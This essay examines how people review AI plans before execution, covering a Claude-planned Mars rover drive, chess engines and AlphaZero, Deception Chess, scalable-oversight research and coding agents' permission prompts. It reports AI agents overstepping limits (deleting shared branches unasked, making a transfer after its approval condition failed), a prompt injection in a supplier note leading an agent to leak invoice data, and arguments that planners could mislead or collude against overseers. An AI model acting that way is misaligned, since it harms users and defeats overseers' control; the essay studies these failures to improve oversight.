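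Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, revised its waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

Before sending anything, the engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic describes the purpose more broadly, as checking the rover's projected positions and predicting hazards along the route. Both descriptions fit what SSim does, though neither organisation names it.

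The large number of variables provides limited reassurance, because even half a million readings about the rover don't show whether a particular patch of sand is soft.

The one correction that Anthropic describes came from another source, pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had worked without. These showed more clearly the sand ripples bordering a narrow passage, so the rover drivers divided the route there into finer steps than Claude had. Anthropic calls the changes minor and says the route otherwise held up well, but it made Claude and so has an interest in that judgement. NASA's announcement doesn't list the changes.

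This is a good example of human inspection working as people hope. The drivers could find the problem only because they had ground-level images that Claude didn't. If Claude had also received the images, the review would have depended on the drivers interpreting them better than Claude did. If neither had received them, the drivers would have been checking the plan against the same information Claude used to produce it.

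An annotated image in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that the rover drivers planned the first stretch of the 10 December drive themselves, using the rover's own pictures of the ground ahead. Pale green boxes mark the "keep-in zones" where the self-driving software could choose its path. NASA's description of a route planned "without the input of human route planners" is therefore slightly too strong for the drive as a whole.

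That day, people set the start of the rover's drive, Claude set the waypoints, and AutoNav chose the path between them. The engineers could inspect Claude's waypoints before the drive but could only set limits on AutoNav's choices.

NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* is an animation built from data that the rover sent back. Black lines ahead of the rover show the paths that AutoNav was considering at each moment, and rover drivers use the animation to understand why it chose one over the others. This makes it a much better record of a decision than a car's passenger screen, which normally shows only the chosen path, but it arrives too late for anyone to change the decision.

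Two short drives are too few to show how often Claude would propose a bad route or how often the drivers would notice. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the planning time, but the benefit depends on how much of the saved time comes from drawing the route and how much from checking it. If the routes are nearly always good, reviewers may also start to check them less carefully, and would then review a planner's first serious mistake less carefully than they reviewed these drives.

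### Time, expertise and the power to stop

| Viewer | Time to judge a plan | Expertise | What the viewer can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo rider | Seconds, with the car moving | None required | The trip, by asking the car to pull over |
| Tesla driver | Seconds or less, while watching the road | A driving licence | A manoeuvre, by braking or steering |
| Robot-arm operator | As long as the operator wants | Varies from volunteers to engineers | The movement, before it starts |
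| Rover planner | Most of a working shift | About a year of half-time training | The drive, before the commands leave Earth |

Whether a system waits for approval matters as much as how much time the overseer has to inspect the plan. A robot arm or rover doesn't act until someone approves its plan, so a confused or distracted overseer causes a delay. A car carries out its plan unless somebody intervenes, so the same lapse lets a bad plan continue. Approval prompts in software also wait for an answer, though people can approve them without reading.

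A car can't simply adopt the rover's procedure. Perseverance's drive on 10 December took two and a half hours, after a day of planning. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the same distance in about 18 seconds. Stopping the car to request approval could also be dangerous, whereas a rover parked on flat ground is usually safe.

Only software is fast enough to check every path a car plans, and Waymo's cars have a separate program that does this. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best models still hallucinate. Waymo competes with firms that build such systems, but a separate check is sensible as long as it makes different mistakes from the planner, as with the SmartVault's second reviewer. If Waymo's checker relies on the same list of detected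 objects as the planner, both could miss an object that isn't on it.

People can still inspect a car's driving offline. Waymo uses an automated "Critic" to flag poor driving in its recordings, generates better alternatives, and tests the changes in simulation before releasing them. Engineers can take as long over a flagged case as a rover planner can over a plan, and a correction applies to the whole fleet. But they are judging past driving or a sample of possible driving.

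Careful review takes much less time per movement when a factory arm repeats the same motion. If the arm makes the movement 5,000 times a day, a ten-minute inspection on the first morning works out to about a tenth of a second per movement that day, and it remains valid for as long as nobody moves the table.

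## Chess engines: exact predictions of plans stronger than human play

A chess engine, a program that analyses positions, prints the moves it recommends and the replies it predicts. The rules determine exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves, and both players can see every piece. Mars rover drivers, by contrast, can run the rover's own software before a drive and still be surprised by the sand. If a person still can't tell whether a chess engine's plan is good, the remaining difficulty is judging the positions it leads to.

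The best engines are also much stronger than any human player, so their users regularly review plans that they couldn't have found themselves. The opponent may still reply differently than the engine predicts, and unless the line ends in checkmate or a draw, the score is only the engine's estimate of who stands better in the final position.

### What the main line leaves out

The line that an engine prints is called the principal variation. In it, each side always plays the move with the best score for that side. A conventional engine computes the scores with the rule

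$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{b}\ v(s_{ab})$$

where $s$ is a position, $a$ is the player's move, $b$ is the opponent's reply and $s_{ab}$ is the position after both. The engine applies the rule repeatedly until it stops searching, and then estimates the value of the positions it has reached. The rejected moves affect the choice but don't appear in the printed line.

Suppose White can leave a knight where a pawn could capture it and use the time to attack. The scores are in pawns, and a positive score favors White.

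| White's move | If Black takes the knight | If Black defends | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack and leave the knight | +6 | +1 | +1 |
| Retreat the knight | Not possible | 0 | 0 |

The principal variation shows White attacking and Black defending. A reviewer will want to know why Black doesn't take the knight. Taking it would give White an easily won position, but the line doesn't show this, so the reviewer has to enter the capture and run the engine again.

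In *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes a 2018 game between AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. A black pawn attacked AlphaZero's knight. AlphaZero left the knight there for three moves, and used the third to push a pawn on the far side of the board from a3 to a4. None of Sadler's engines rated the pawn move highly, and he needed some time to understand it. Stockfish answered with a queen move that he found unnatural, so the game didn't show what AlphaZero had prepared against the natural reply. Sadler worked that out himself, and AlphaZero's analysis later matched his. AlphaZero planned to swing a rook across the third row, and the pawn on a3 had been in its way. Sadler calls this plan exceptionally strong.

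A complete check would need an answer to every possible reply. If each side has about 30 legal moves per turn, a plan that covers five successive replies by the opponent must handle $30^5$, or about 24 million, sequences. Trying every move for both sides would take $30^{10}$, or about 590 trillion. Checking a plan therefore takes far less work than finding one by trying everything, but a person can't do either in full. Strong players examine only the replies that look dangerous, so they rely on their own judgement, which is weaker than the engine's.

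### A queen for a bishop, a knight and a pawn

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) analyses a position in which a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero instead played it to g5, two squares further along the same diagonal. Black can drive the bishop back to e3 by pushing a pawn to h6. White has apparently wasted time, since the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move except that Black has a free pawn move.

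In one critical line, the players exchange knights and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black then moves a knight, which uncovers an attack on the queen. White ignores the attack and takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes a bishop. On the usual scale, a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3 and a queen 9. White has given up 9 points for 7, so a reviewer who counts points would probably reject the line at this point.

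According to Schut and colleagues, White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. Neither line runs to checkmate, so this is analysis rather than proof, but it shows how much can depend on whether a pawn has advanced one square.

In the principal variation for AlphaZero's move, Black exchanges knights at once, so the sacrifice doesn't occur. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster agreed that provoking the pawn was clever. His quoted reasons were that it weakened one of Black's plans and gave White a target for a pawn advance, and he didn't mention the queen. So an expert can approve a good plan without seeing the line that most needs checking.

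### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn such ideas. AlphaZero plans by tree search, as MuZero does, and the researchers compared the line that the search chose with lines that it rejected. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's internal numbers at step $t$ of a chosen and a rejected line, they looked for the vector $v$ with the smallest total of absolute values such that

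$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\qquad\text{for every step }t$$

They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. They treated each vector as a concept, such as gaining space while restricting the opponent.

To find the vectors that were useful for teaching, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's own games.

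A vector has no name or explanation, so the researchers taught each concept by example. Four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700, first tried to solve a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's lines for those positions and tried to solve new ones from the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages and puzzle totals.

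| Grandmaster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. The result is encouraging, but the fourth player gained only one position, and the new positions may have been easier than the old ones. The researchers had compared their network student with one trained on random AlphaZero positions, but they ran no such comparison for the grandmasters, who might have improved as much by studying any of AlphaZero's moves.

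Some failures matter more for oversight than others. In their written comments on the last set, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. One rejected a pawn advance because Black could answer with a rook move that kept an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's line, White allows the rook move and keeps advancing, and the rook ends up badly placed. The grandmaster had thought of the right plan and the right objection to it, but misjudged the resulting position.

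The experiment tested whether people can learn from good plans. It included no bad plans, so it didn't test whether the grandmasters could reject them, which is an overseer's main job.

### Deception Chess

Zane (2023) organised a small trial of two games, described in *Deception Chess*. A weak player faces a computer opponent and gets advice from three stronger players over text chat. One adviser is honest and the other two want the player to lose. The setup imitates a situation in which people have to rely on AI systems that know more than they do and may be lying.

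| | First game | Second game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player | Rated very roughly 800–900 | New to chess |
| Advisers | Very roughly 1500–1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Computer opponent | Perhaps 1200–1300 | 1400 on Chess.com, probably too high |
| Time used | About 2.5 hours | Just over 2 hours |
| Result | Won | Lost |

The first player won without working out whom to trust. At the end, the player gave a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. Earlier, the honest adviser favoured an aggressive queen move, and this liar argued that it was a plot. The player chose the quieter move, which was best. Later the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, and the player refused because it looked suspicious. The computer also made several mistakes. The win is therefore weak evidence about whether the player could judge advice.

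In the second game, a dishonest adviser suggested capturing a rook with a knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but the player was running out of time and captured immediately. White then took Black's queen. The player, who had also misunderstood some of the chess notation, said afterwards that he was sure this adviser was lying.

Zane thought that the wider gap in skill had helped the liars. The advisers could discuss only a move or two ahead with a beginner, and otherwise had to argue from general principles, where the honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions. That seems plausible, but the two games also differed in the players, the advisers and the opponent, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Arguments over single positions would give more data per hour than full games. *AI debate*, a follow-up challenge for amateur players, uses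 this format, with a scripted argument between two imaginary AI advisers.

### One adviser or two

Larger experiments come from research on scalable oversight, which studies how weaker overseers can supervise stronger AI systems. Many compare debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers, with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that weak language models judging stronger ones did slightly better with a consultant than with a debate when the adviser had chosen the right answer, but much worse when the adviser had chosen the wrong one. A person reading an engine's line is in much the same position as a judge with a consultant.

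People have trouble with consultants too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The paper proposes that a person accept a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

A reviewer can check a chess engine's plan by picking an opponent's reply that the predicted line doesn't include and asking the engine for its answer. But if only one of 30 replies refutes the plan, trying ten at random will miss it two-thirds of the time. So the reviewer needs to know which replies are worth trying, or get help from someone who does.

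*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how often weaker AI systems would succeed in overseeing one that is 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the stronger chess player would expect to score ten points in eleven games. The estimates are for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a stronger one that then becomes the next checker. Success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame. The rates were lower for stronger systems. Success evidently depends a great deal on the task, so results from chess may not carry over to other subjects.

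### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known argument against relying on inspection is in Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be lethal. In the later edition, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he writes that people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good".

Yudkowsky argues that a system smarter than us in some domain considers options that we don't, so we can't check all the possibilities ourselves. He adds that its outputs take effect through the real world, which we only partly understand, and that any plan powerful enough to matter will rely on facts that the system has discovered and we haven't. If we could always understand every effect of its plans beforehand, he argues, the system would have to be much weaker than us in that domain. He concludes that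 no plan is both safely checkable by people and powerful enough to save the world from other dangerous AI systems.

He compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they don't know.

Evidence from chess supports the first step. Grandmasters knew every rule, but they missed AlphaZero's moves and sometimes considered and rejected them. The second step doesn't apply to chess, because the rules fully determine the position after each move.

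### Replies

One reply is that checking a plan can be easier than finding it. In the second Deception Chess game, the refutation was one move long, and a beginner with a few more minutes could have verified that the queen was undefended. People can also verify a short forced checkmate that they would never have found. So a much stronger player still produces some plans that we can check completely. But a rule allowing only such plans would have excluded AlphaZero's pawn move to a4 and its bishop move to g5. Yudkowsky claims that the plans that matter most would be ones we can't check completely, and evidence from chess can't settle whether he is right.

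Another reply is that people can judge an outcome without understanding the method. Anyone in the thirteenth century could have felt the cold air from an air conditioner. Similarly, according to a report in *New In Chess*, AlphaZero won games by giving up pawns and even pieces for a lasting initiative, which most chess experts would have considered impossible against Stockfish until they saw it.

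But in both examples, somebody has to run the plan first. Before then, a person can inspect only its predicted outcome, which is unusually easy in chess. A checkmate at the end of a line needs no interpretation. An evaluation such as "White is slightly better" is itself a forecast, but a reviewer can test it by playing on from that position as often as they like. Few other fields have a simulator this accurate, and a predicted picture may hide the fact that matters, as when a screen in front of the SmartVault's camera hides whether the diamond is still there.

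A third reply is that AI assistants can help people judge plans. If a planner learns to foresee a plan's long-term effects, its developers may be able to train an assistant on the same data to point those effects out. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reviews research on people working with AI systems, cites a 2022 finding that people and AI together answered questions better than either did alone. It also cites other work in which the benefit depended heavily on the task.

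Chess partly supports this reply. An engine can refute a blunder in seconds, which would have saved the second Deception Chess player. But Sadler's other engines did not rate a strong move highly, so an overseer who relied on them might have rejected it. Sadler settled the matter with his own analysis and AlphaZero's, but a reviewer who asks the planner to confirm its own plan gets no independent check. Yudkowsky also expects that sufficiently advanced systems could cooperate against people who rely on one to check another.

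An engine's user has other advantages that the overseer of a more general system may lack. The engine is not optimized to win the user's approval, whereas a planner that searches for plans a reviewer will approve will tend to find ones that mislead the reviewer. Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster only a few dozen positions, to avoid overburdening them, while an overseer may have to review far more steps in one working day. A chess player who misjudges a position can set up the pieces again, but Yudkowsky mainly worries about a first attempt that kills everyone if it fails.

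He grants that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, where the person can check every possibility. He predicts that people would lose in complicated domains they understand poorly, such as the human mind. Chess lies somewhere in between, because people know its rules completely but it has far too many positions for anyone to check.

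## Language-model agents: reviewing long plans before they run

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions such as clicking a link, running a command or sending an email. An ordinary user can understand most of these steps individually, whereas judging a chess engine's plan takes a strong player. The model can also state its plan, or the result it expects, in plain words, so a reader doesn't need a decoder or a probe. Reviewers struggle mainly with the number of steps and with harm that no single step reveals.

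### A world model that answers in sentences

Language models have read a great deal about websites, so they can often guess what a click will do. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, used this to build WebDreamer, a web agent whose world model is a language model. It repeats four steps:

1. A language model proposes several actions for the current page and drops the irrelevant ones.
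2. For each remaining action, a language model briefly describes how the page would change.
3. A language model scores each description as 1 (task complete), 0.5 (on track) or 0 (wrong), and WebDreamer averages several such scores.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest average and looks at the new page.

In one example, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. It clicks "Electronics", whose predicted result scores 0.8.

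The main alternative, tree search, tries actions on the site itself and goes back when they don't work. That requires a copy of the site that researchers can reset, since an agent on a real site may be unable to cancel an order or delete a new account.

| Tasks solved | VisualWebArena (resettable sites) | Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | Mind2Web-Live (live sites) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No look-ahead | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
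| Tree search | 26.2% | Not feasible | Not feasible |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |

When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the language model score the actions directly, only a small part of the gain remained. The written predictions therefore affect the choice, and an overseer could read the same sentences used for scoring.

However, those sentences describe only one step ahead. With a horizon of two or three steps, WebDreamer performed worse because the model proposed actions that weren't available on the page it had just predicted. The rollouts for different actions also became hard to tell apart, since they all looked roughly right. An overseer comparing longer previews would have the same trouble telling them apart.

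*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes agents that propose actions, simulate each one and score the results. Most must then carry out one of the candidates, even if all of them look bad. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) let a judge model reject every candidate and send its reasons back to the model that proposes actions. Their agent, WAC, solved 24.5% of the VisualWebArena tasks, 1.8 percentage points more than earlier methods. That is about four more of the 233 tasks, which could be chance. After a fixed number of rounds, WAC carries out the highest-scoring candidate even if the judge found it inadequate. A system with a human overseer could stop and ask the overseer at that point.

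### Predictions that read well and turn out wrong

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The world model looked up similar pickups that had succeeded and predicted that the agent would get a soap bottle out of a bin. The game replied, "Nothing happens." This error is much like the one in robot videos that show a failed grasp succeeding, but text has no blur that could reveal the error to a reader.

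Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *R-WoM* that language models predict the next state of a computer well but get worse quickly when they have to plan a whole procedure. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a model as a world model raised the share of computer responses it predicted correctly in command-line tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%.

Searching through more plans can make the forecasts less trustworthy. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent playing the board game Diplomacy sampled several moves, had a language model predict the board after each, and chose the move with the best predicted result. When the model had the other players' upcoming moves, considering more candidates improved the real results. When it didn't, the predicted gain grew with the number of candidates but the real gain hardly changed. This is the optimizer's curse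 again, so a reviewer who read only the forecasts would pick the same overrated plan.

An agent may also ignore a good prediction. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let agents try actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. Some rarely did, and most models did worse on average when they had this option. Qian and colleagues blame the agents' decisions about when to simulate and how to interpret the results. An overseer who sees an accurate forecast therefore can't assume that the agent took it into account.

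### What a coding agent's plan leaves out

Coding agents, which read files, edit code and run commands, state what they intend to do more often than they predict the results. A permission prompt lets the user approve or reject a single command. In a plan-approval mode, the agent writes out its approach to the whole task and waits for the user to accept or reject it.

A plan can be easy to read and still omit the detail that makes it dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent selected branches on the shared server by name and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan that said "delete old branches" would have looked fine because it repeated the user's request.

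### How the load grows

Suppose a reviewer catches each bad step with probability 0.99, independently of the others. If a plan has 50 bad steps, the chance of catching all of them is

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$$

so even this very careful reviewer lets at least one through about 40% of the time. With 200 bad steps, the chance of catching them all is 13%.

This matters when the reviewer strikes out bad steps and lets the rest run. If a single objection stops the whole plan, a plan with many bad steps is easy to stop, and the hard case is one bad step among hundreds of good ones. False alarms also add up, as they do with a large panel of probes.

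Uncertain outcomes also add to the reviewer's load. If each of ten steps can turn out in three ways, the plan has $3^{10}=59{,}049$ possible courses, and a preview shows one of them. Even if the outcome shown has an 80% chance at every step, the preview matches what happens at every step only about 11% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent has to improvise from a situation the reviewer never saw.

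Agents are also taking on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a system's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If reviewing a plan took a tenth as long as doing the work, a 16-hour task would need more than an hour and a half of review. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, stress that the horizon doesn't show how long an agent can safely run unattended, and add that many uses demand much better reliability than 50%.

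### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, compared with an earlier figure of 93%. Since most commands are harmless, a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command. But they may reject a plan because they want a different approach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans were dangerous.

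Anthropic also ran a controlled test in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain the decline over a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

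An approval prompt may not contain the evidence a reviewer needs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are both fine, and only the file's history shows the violation.

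Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the screen shows | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's rules and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
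| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Adding the consequence statement improved results by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the violations. Half the requests in the study were violations, and reviewers who rarely see one would probably do worse.

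### A supervisor that can step in once

A language model could do the reviewing instead. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated online shop, where small language models handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A supervisor model reviewed each recorded run. Before every irreversible action (a refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or final sign-off), it saw the run so far and could either let the action go ahead or replace it. It could step in only once per run and was not told whether the run would end in failure.

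To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its exact state before the action and let the original agent carry on, five times with the supervisor's replacement $a'$ and five times with the agent's own action $a$:

$$\text{effect}=\text{success rate after }a'-\text{success rate after }a$$

The second term removes successes the agent would have had anyway on another try. The test used 62 runs that reliably failed and 25 that reliably succeeded. Four of the five supervisors also did a second task, in which they saw a whole run, knew it had failed, and could correct any one step.

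| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs, live | Effect when correcting afterwards | Needless interventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 points | +47.1 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | Not compared | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | +32.3 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | +37.1 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | +45.2 | 3 of 25 |

A single well-placed correction rescued many runs, and a small open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did about as well as the best performer. GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at explaining a failure afterwards than at preventing it, and this was the only significant gap between the two tasks. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake later. Anyone choosing a supervisor should therefore test it on live runs.

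The supervisors look better in this test than they would if failures were rarer, because 71% of the runs were heading for failure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs would fail, and a supervisor steps in on all of those and on 12% of the rest, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did. It would step in 164 times, 114 of them needlessly. The needless interventions did little harm in the simulated shop, but a person who had to deal with each one might soon stop taking them seriously.

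### Asking people less often

Reviewing only irreversible steps takes much less time. The failing runs in *ReplayRCA* averaged 66 steps, while a run had an average of 17 points at which the supervisor could step in. At 33 seconds per decision, the time people took with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewing those points would take about 9 minutes, compared with 36 for every step. The supervisors' results show that failures can often still be prevented at these points. But the reviewer also needs the history, because in the invoice example the agent prepared the leak in an earlier, reversible step.

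A summary of the history saves reading, but the evidence that it improves decisions is still weak. People approved 7 of 30 requests with the consequence statement and 7 of 30 with the plain log when the violation depended on several earlier steps. The summary also has to come from a reliable source. Hossain and colleagues built theirs from a record of what the agent did, not from the agent's account. Their monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on it would sometimes read a reassuring summary of a forbidden action.

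The evidence is strongest for automated reviewers, though much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells one. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, and a language-model classifier checks riskier actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Unlike a person approving a written plan, it does not receive the agent's explanations for its actions, which might influence it to approve them.

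In the test with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so they were a poor second check here. If the two had made independent mistakes, the testers would have caught about 16.

The classifier performs worse on real cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions in actual use, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

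Users can also set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies rules for everyday consequences, such as spending money or deleting files. Such rules spare people repeated decisions, but they can easily be too broad. About 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have a rule that lets the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

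### Whether the agent does what the user approved

A plan written in words doesn't bind an agent by itself. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which a coding agent, using one of four language models, tried to fix real software bugs. The standard instructions set out a plan with four phases: find the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a test, change the code, and check the fix. Liu and colleagues measured compliance as

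$$PC=(\text{coverage}\times\text{order}\times\text{fidelity})^{1/3}$$

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, order is the share carried out in the right order, and fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that were not in the plan. An agent that finds the faulty code, changes it and stops would score $(0.5\times0.5\times1)^{1/3}\approx0.63$.

Compliance varied by model. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely added anything but often left phases out or changed their order. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations and raised the success rate. Those plans came from the agent's developers, and a model may follow a user-approved plan more closely. But the model receives that plan in much the same way, as text, and the plan's influence may fade as error messages and file contents accumulate after it.

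A user's decision about a specific action is more binding because software can enforce it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents carried out approved actions and skipped rejected ones. Three language models completed 293 of 300 approved actions and none of 300 rejected ones. The surrounding software was less reliable. One framework, CrewAI, lost half of the approved actions when it resumed after a pause, and 4 of 59 public workflows went ahead after the user clicked "Reject". In another test, a user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. A second payment then used up the reserve, and the agent made the transfer anyway.
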